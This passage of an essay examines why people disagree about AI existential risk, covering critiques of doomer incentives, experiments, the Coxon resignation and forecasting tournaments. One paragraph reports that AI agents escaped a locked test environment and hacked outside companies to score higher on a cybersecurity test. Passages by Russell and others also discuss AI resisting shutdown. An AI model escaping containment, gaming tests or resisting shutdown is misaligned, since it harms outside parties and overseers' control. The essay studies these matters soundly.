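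In a 2024 paper, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres call this ancestry TESCREAL, for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. These movements are concerned with remaking humanity through technology or with doing the most good over a very long future. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements share members and ideas, are rooted in twentieth-century eugenics, and together drive the race to build AI as capable as people.

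The overlap is real, but it can't explain why some members are afraid, because the same circles produced both people who want superintelligence as soon as possible and people who want to ban it. Sigal Samuel notes in *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They're selling a worldview* that Yudkowsky started out wanting to speed it up.

An idea's descent from a mistaken belief shows that the idea is mistaken only if the argument for it still depends on that belief. Some people who worry about AI doom rest their case on trillions of future lives, and Cegłowski is right to be wary of multiplying enormous numbers by tiny probabilities. But a 10% chance of killing the eight billion people now alive means 800 million expected deaths, even without counting future people. Cegłowski's own account of the alchemists is a good counterexample to dismissing ideas because of their origins. He says the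 alchemists were obsessed with mercury and the philosopher's stone but were right that matter consists of tiny pieces, and that physicists can now turn base metals into gold.

Fiction is another possible source of the fear. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed about 300 works for the AI Narratives project at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, and paired common hopes for intelligent machines with fears, such as the hope of dominance with the fear of an uprising. One scholar interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* observed that vivid stories make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that doesn't make it the greatest risk. Fiction can bias people either way, since a memorable film may make a takeover feel likely or too silly to consider. Andreessen relies on the second effect when he dismisses killer robots "like you see in the movies".

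### A worry for the comfortable

In 2016 Kate Crawford, who studies the social effects of AI, wrote in *The New York Times* that the loudest voices on superintelligence belonged to affluent white men. She suggested that for them the biggest threat might be a machine predator, while biased systems were already hurting other people. Lennard (2026) makes a similar charge in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calling talk of existential risk "highly convenient" for executives who face growing opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms. In a 2023 editorial discussed in *Big bang, low bar*, *Nature*'s editors also urged people to stop talking about a future doomsday.

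Comfort may well affect which dangers a person notices first, but extinction would not spare the poor.

Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts inflated claims about a technology's power and turns them into warnings. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt borrows an example from the journalist Joseph Bernstein. People who warned that Facebook advertising had swung elections were helping Facebook sell ads, because advertisers would love a machine that can persuade anyone of anything. But this kind of criticism is a mistake only if the claims really are inflated. That was easier to assume about language models in 2021 than it is now.

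The claim that doom talk distracts people from present harms is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short lead texts about either AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, except for a control group that read none. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter.

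The doom headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. If they also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen.

| Effect of doom headlines on ratings of immediate harms | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
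| Likelihood (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Only the +0.18 effect remained clearly significant after correction for the number of hypotheses, and it is in the opposite direction from distraction. The −0.42 effect is the only result that supports the critics, but it narrowly missed the usual significance threshold and did not recur in the larger June experiment. Participants in that experiment thought immediate harms considerably more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

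This is decent evidence that reading about doom doesn't stop people from worrying about biased algorithms or lost jobs. Lennard's complaint is mostly about executives and governments, though. People can worry about several risks at once, but a legislature has limited time, and these experiments can't show whether a hearing on extinction displaces one on data centres.

### Baptists and bootleggers

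Economists sometimes describe reform movements as alliances of "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after two groups that supported Prohibition in the United States. Baptists believed that alcohol was ruining society, while bootleggers profited from selling it illegally. Andreessen compares sincere doomers to the Baptists, and AI chief executives who want regulation to protect them from start-ups and open-source competitors to the bootleggers. He also counts safety researchers as bootleggers because, he says, they are "paid to be doomers". He suspects that people who warn about AI while building it are boasting about how important their work is, and advises readers to watch what they do instead of what they say.

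Andrew Ng, an AI researcher and entrepreneur, gives a fuller list of incentives in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. Fear can help a company burden its rivals with regulation, attract investors, because a technology that could destroy the world seems valuable, and bring attention. Ng says he has seen people make mild warnings, enjoy the praise, become more alarmist over time, and then keep going because they wanted to stay consistent. This last explanation is the most plausible on his list, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. But Ng admits that any particular person's motives are "hard to guess", which he says is why he usually argues about policies instead.

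A donation shows how hard it is to tell sincere concern about AI from financial interest. *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the money in July 2026 to a political group that favours AI safeguards. Someone who believed safeguards were needed would make that donation, and so would someone who expected to profit from them.

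Optimists have incentives too. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, and the technology blog Disconnect points out that the firm was one of the biggest promoters of cryptocurrency before that market collapsed. Employees of AI companies often own shares whose value depends on the companies being allowed to continue. If a financial interest is enough to dismiss a view, Andreessen's essay can be dismissed as well. People who work in AI safety may also have feared AI before they took the job, in which case the salary didn't cause the belief. It would be stronger evidence of bias if someone's P(doom) rose after they were hired.

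It isn't clear that predicting doom attracts investment or public support. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, complains that investors "toss in billions more" whenever doomers scream about extinction. But when *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 members of the public, not investors, existential risk was the worst theme for mobilising them in every demographic group, and jobs and children were the best. Lennard mentions that AI stocks fell during the alarm of September 2026, although share prices can move over a few days for many reasons. Perhaps investors like to hear that AI is powerful but not that it could kill everyone.

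### The Coxon dispute

That alarm began on September 8, when a 27-year-old researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, were "gambling with our lives". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, stresses that Coxon called the companies' safety work inadequate, not fake. Coxon also said that researchers who see the danger carry on because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. According to paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and published a plan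 to keep building.

Critics soon looked for a financial motive. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, argues that Coxon belonged to the effective altruist movement before he ever worked on a large model. He cites a 2021 fellowship at Newspeak House, a London college with reported effective altruist funding, and a $20,159 scholarship from Good Ventures, the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, though he calls the exact figure "online gossip". If Goertzel is right, Coxon's fear did not begin with what he saw at work, and his testimony is less independent of the movement than it seemed. But Goertzel also thinks the fear is sincere, and he repeats the report that Coxon left two months before his shares vested, which would be a strange choice for someone motivated by money.

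In a much larger allegation on X, Kevin Bass (2026) claimed that Good Ventures holds Anthropic stock whose value grew from $500 million to more than $7.7 billion in about 16 months, and that it funds both groups that publicise AI doom and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". Even if the figures are right, a shared funder doesn't show that anyone altered an evaluation. An evaluator that needed Anthropic to prosper would also have a reason to call its models safe, yet Bass accuses the same network of exaggerating the danger. Both claims can be true only if talk of doom makes Anthropic more valuable, which nobody has established.

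Tyler Johnston's *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026) examines the financial ties of AI safety's critics. Johnston collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted the posts of dozens of accounts into nine lines of attack, such as calling effective altruism a "doomer cult". Each spiked just after the resignation. Many of the accounts had ties to the White House, the AI industry or its political groups, some of which Andreessen's firm funds. Johnston concedes that the safety side is also well funded, and that some of the heaviest posters had no known links to industry. Because he found the accounts by searching for these attacks, his data can show who spread them, but not how many people would have doubted Coxon anyway.

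Marcus, who took neither side, thinks the talk of extinction by 2030 is wrong and that doomers have made the AI companies richer. But he rejects the attacks on Coxon's character and believes that many people inside the companies mean what they say. These views are consistent, because doomers could have enriched the companies without a conspiracy.

### What the employees asked for

Six weeks before Coxon resigned, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The number of signers soon passed 1,200, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

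A cynic can read the letter as marketing, since it says that the companies may be close to automating their own research. The signers also gave up little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who endorses the letter in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, notes that it asks for preparation and not for a slower pace now. The bootlegger explanation fits less well, because limits at the frontier would bind the signers' own employers first, although a company in the lead might benefit from a rule that kept it there. The letter is hardest to reconcile with the idea that shares and salaries stop people from seeing danger, because the signers had both and still warned that AI could advance beyond anyone's ability to control it.

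Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) offers another way to understand the letter. Suppose each of two companies rates racing ahead alone at 4, both slowing down at 3, both racing at 2, and slowing down alone at 1. Racing is better for each company whatever the other does, so both race and get 2, when they could both have had 3. A company in this position can sincerely want an enforced slowdown and keep racing until it gets one. Andreessen's advice to watch people's actions therefore doesn't work here, because sincere and insincere companies would act alike. (The numbers would also suit a cartel whose members wanted to spend less on research, so they can't prove sincerity either.)

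The letter's timing suggests that something besides money was involved. According to Axios, OpenAI revealed a week before the letter appeared that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training. Employees who had just watched that happen had a reason to be frightened that was unrelated to their pay, though pay may better explain why they kept working.

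## Biases toward complacency, and what studies of both sides found

People worried about AI doom make the opposite charge, that ordinary habits of mind lead people to underrate catastrophes. Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) set out most of this argument. The chapter reviews decades of experiments on how people judge risks and considers how each bias would affect judgements about the end of the world.

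### Birds, bank tellers and extinction

People often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples, a habit known as the availability heuristic. When the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked whether more English words start with R or have R as their third letter, most people said more start with R. "Rope" comes to mind more easily than "park", but words with R as their third letter are more common. The same habit distorts estimates of how people die. Participants in a 1978 study thought accidents killed as many people as disease, when disease kills about 16 times as many. A follow-up found that such errors closely matched which deaths the newspapers reported. Yudkowsky suspects that people underestimate the risk of human extinction because nobody remembers one.

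That was a reasonable guess in 2008. But the newspaper result could now count against people worried about AI doom, because news readers have seen many stories about AI killing everyone.

Scope neglect is the tendency to care about a problem without much regard to its size. Researchers asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to pay for covering oil ponds in which migrating birds drown. The average answer was $80 in the group told this would save 2,000 birds, $78 in the group told 20,000 and $88 in the group told 200,000. People respond similarly when human lives are at stake. In a study of drinking water, a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the amount people would pay only fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23.

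Yudkowsky complained that nobody had done experiments on the psychology of extinction itself. Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber later did some, in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). They asked members of the public to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. An argument by the philosopher Derek Parfit suggests that the step from 80% to 100% is much worse than the step from nothing to 80%, because survivors could rebuild, while extinction would end everything that might have followed. Only about a quarter of participants saw it that way. The share rose to about half when the researchers told people to consider the long-term consequences.

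Scope neglect and the extinction experiment concern how bad people think a catastrophe would be, not how likely they think it is. They might explain why someone who accepts a 10% risk of AI doom does nothing about it, but they can't explain why someone else puts the risk at 0.1%.

The conjunction fallacy, in which people judge two things together to be more probable than one of them alone, does affect probability estimates. Tversky and Kahneman described a woman called Linda, a bright and outspoken former philosophy student who cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 88 undergraduates to rank statements about her from most to least probable. 89% ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" above "bank teller". That can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Professional analysts made the same mistake. One group gave a higher probability to a Russian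 invasion of Poland together with a break in US–Soviet relations than another group gave to the break alone.

This bias counts against detailed doom stories. Every date, factory and drone in a scenario like *AI 2027* makes the story more vivid but less probable. Yudkowsky admits he made this mistake in an early forecast, which gave a 90% chance of AI arriving between 2005 and 2025, with a peak in 2018. By 2008 it seemed to him "like complete gibberish". Detailed reassurance has the same weakness, because an argument that AI is safe because of A, B, C, D and E may depend on all five being true.

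People also tend to overestimate the chance that a whole series of events will happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of several will. If seven independent steps each have a 90% chance, all seven happen only 48% of the time. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance, at least one happens 52% of the time. Critics usually describe AI doom as a series of steps that must all happen, while doomers tend to describe it as many dangers, any one of which would be enough. Both descriptions are partly right, because each route to doom has several steps and there may be many routes. So people can't tell from the bias alone whether to raise or lower their estimate.

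### Looking away

Stuart Russell thinks many of his fellow AI researchers have avoided the problem. He answers some of their arguments in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*. A common one is that people can always switch the machine off. Russell answers that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that and would prevent it, for the same reason the coffee robot would. Andrew Ng once compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell replies that a better comparison is planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they would breathe there.

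Another deflection is that superintelligence is too far away. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni surveyed AI experts in 2016, found that most expected it to take more than 25 years, and called this "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe responded in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, asking why anyone should ignore a catastrophe because it was more than 25 years off. They added that Etzioni could just as easily have announced that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

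Russell's answers are good, but he chose which arguments to answer. A critic could compile an equally embarrassing list of bad arguments for doom. The argument that advanced AI is too far off to worry about has lost the most plausibility, now that the leading companies talk about automating their own research.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that for most of his career he didn't think about how people might misuse his work. The results seemed far from human abilities, and he saw the research as a "pure pursuit of knowledge". He now thinks this was short-sighted, and that he also paid too little attention to the chance of losing control of superhuman AI. After ChatGPT appeared, he cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from decades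 or centuries to between 5 and 20 years. TIME's *Yoshua Bengio* reports that he had a "visceral" reaction to the chatbot, which he compared to learning that he had been building a bomb, and that he spent months adjusting emotionally.

He would have been more comfortable continuing to believe that his life's work was good for the world, which makes his confession more credible. But people are poor judges of why they believe things, and a sceptic could say that shock distorted his later view more than comfort had distorted his earlier one. The main cause he gives for the change is rather ordinary, which is that he had thought human-level AI was a long way off and then it seemed closer.

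### Eight weeks of argument

In forecasting studies, both sides can at least answer the same questions. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament with 169 people. About half were experts on various threats to humanity, and half were superforecasters, generalists with a record of accurate forecasts in tournaments. Teams discussed each question and wrote down their reasons. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, reports that the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would reduce the human population below 5,000 by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. According to the report introduced in the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), neither group moved the other much, despite months of discussion.

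The organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to reward accuracy, so on long-run questions they rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast. The people who were best at this were less worried. Among the top fifth, the median forecast was 0.088% for superforecasters and 0.24% for experts, of whom there were only five. Better judges may see less danger, but superforecasters did well mainly by predicting other superforecasters, who form a small social group and talk to one another a lot.

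They also gave extinction by AI before 2030 a probability of 0.0001%, or one in a million. Yudkowsky's chapter cites an experiment in which people who claimed odds of at least a million to one were right only 90% of the time. (Those people were comparing causes of death, and had no record as forecasters. Anyone who turned every confident denial into a 10% chance would have to worry about a great many things.)

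The institute tried again in spring 2023 with fewer people and more time. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an eight-week collaboration between 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Both groups estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. This definition excludes a form of AI doom in which AI permanently takes control but keeps billions of people alive and prosperous.

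The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's small drop wasn't all due to the sceptics. Three of the six members who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

The researchers considered four explanations for the gap. They found little support for the explanation that participants weren't trying or didn't understand each other, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much either. Participants looked for questions that would have answers by 2030 and would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI had dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown.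 A yes would worry the sceptics, and a no would reassure the concerned group. Averaged over both answers, learning the result would be expected to shrink a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by only 5%, to about 21.5.

Expectations about the longer run mattered more. Both groups thought there was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically useful thinking by 2100. They also gave fairly similar odds, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, that AI would lead to some terrible outcome within a thousand years, such as extinction, the loss of half the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. It is hard to call the sceptics complacent when they see a 30% chance of disaster and one of them remarked that even "a 1% risk is a high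 risk".

The last explanation was a difference in worldview. Sceptics started from the view that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived. The concerned group also put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. I would not call either starting point a bias.

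Each picks out a set of past cases to compare AI with, and nothing in the cases themselves settles which set it belongs to.

Another result fits a psychological explanation better. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly because peers would have learned something new, but they can't rule out conformity. Conformity can lead people to underestimate a danger as well as exaggerate it. In an experiment that Yudkowsky describes, 75% of people who were alone when smoke came under the door reported it, compared with 10% of those sitting with two people who ignored it.

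The participants don't represent forecasters and experts in general. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with ties to effective altruism, paid for the study, and its staff helped choose the concerned group. But *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), a much larger analysis of public arguments, found a similar disagreement. It used language models to identify the reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, including 209 conclusions about existential risk. Optimists and pessimists seldom disagreed about present facts or values. LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider extinction unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from a failure. The method captures only what people say, so it can't detect a hope or fear that made one forecast more attractive than another.

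### Familiarity and persuasion

Sceptics might be less worried because they haven't heard the arguments. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how well they knew several ideas from safety research. Of these experts, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The survey also covered "scalable oversight", which means ways of supervising AI systems that are more capable than people. Among those who knew that idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

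Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But people who were already worried about AI may have been more likely to read about it, and those who work among worried colleagues may pick up both the vocabulary and the worry. Also, only about two dozen respondents knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% is roughly four people. About eight respondents were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship that funded the survey. If all eight knew the term and none trusted the off switch, excluding them would raise the figure to four out of 16, or 25%, which is closer to 41%.

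The survey also tested Field's explanation by having respondents read one of four passages, including a warning by Russell and, for comparison, a magazine article that didn't mention extinction. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, Russell's passage should have changed more minds than the article. None of the passages changed opinions much, although a few minutes of reading is a weak test. Sceptics can also make the same complaint about the most concerned respondents, who knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

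Listening to a speaker for an hour seems to change people's views more than reading a passage for a few minutes. In March 2026, Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, then discussed objections with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, and took questions. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compared 89 attendees' estimates, before and after the event, of the probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment if AI companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median estimate rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. Nine of the 15 people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates and none lowered them, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised them.

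Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, and gave the talk. Doomers can say that the newcomers were hearing good arguments for the first time, while the experts already knew them. Sceptics can say that a persuasive speaker will move people who don't know the objections, and that the experts did know them. The survey can't separate these explanations, though a second audience hearing an equally good speaker on the other side would have helped. The people who came were also unusually worried to begin with, given that the median AI researcher answered a similar question with 5% in 2023. Before the talk, those who knew more about the arguments were no more worried than those who knew less, which fits poorly with Field's explanation.

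### Who saw the progress coming

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities that each group gave to four AI results. Three were scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

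| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH (mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters by much more. Assuming that the world changes slowly made their AI forecasts worse. But both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change.

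Later forecasts of AI progress were also mostly too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd had expected faster progress than most, but was still too cautious. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

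Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes another survey. Its median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, close to the result of 40.7%. The same forecasters were 20 points too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skills.

These errors are a good reason to distrust anyone who dismisses AI doom because they think advanced AI is far away. They matter less for the rest of the disagreement. P(doom) is roughly the chance that very capable AI arrives, multiplied by the chance that doom follows if it does, and test scores and revenue are mostly evidence about whether it arrives.

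After the tournament, its organisers also asked participants to assume that AI able to replace human labour cheaply, or to transform the world just as deeply, would arrive by 2070. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. So a superforecaster could correct a large error about when such AI would arrive and still be far less worried than the experts. To go from 1% to 20%, they would have to change their mind about what the AI would do and whether anyone could stop it, and a mathematics test can't settle either question.

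The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether participants who made better short-run forecasts had different views about long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero, so the most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the rest.
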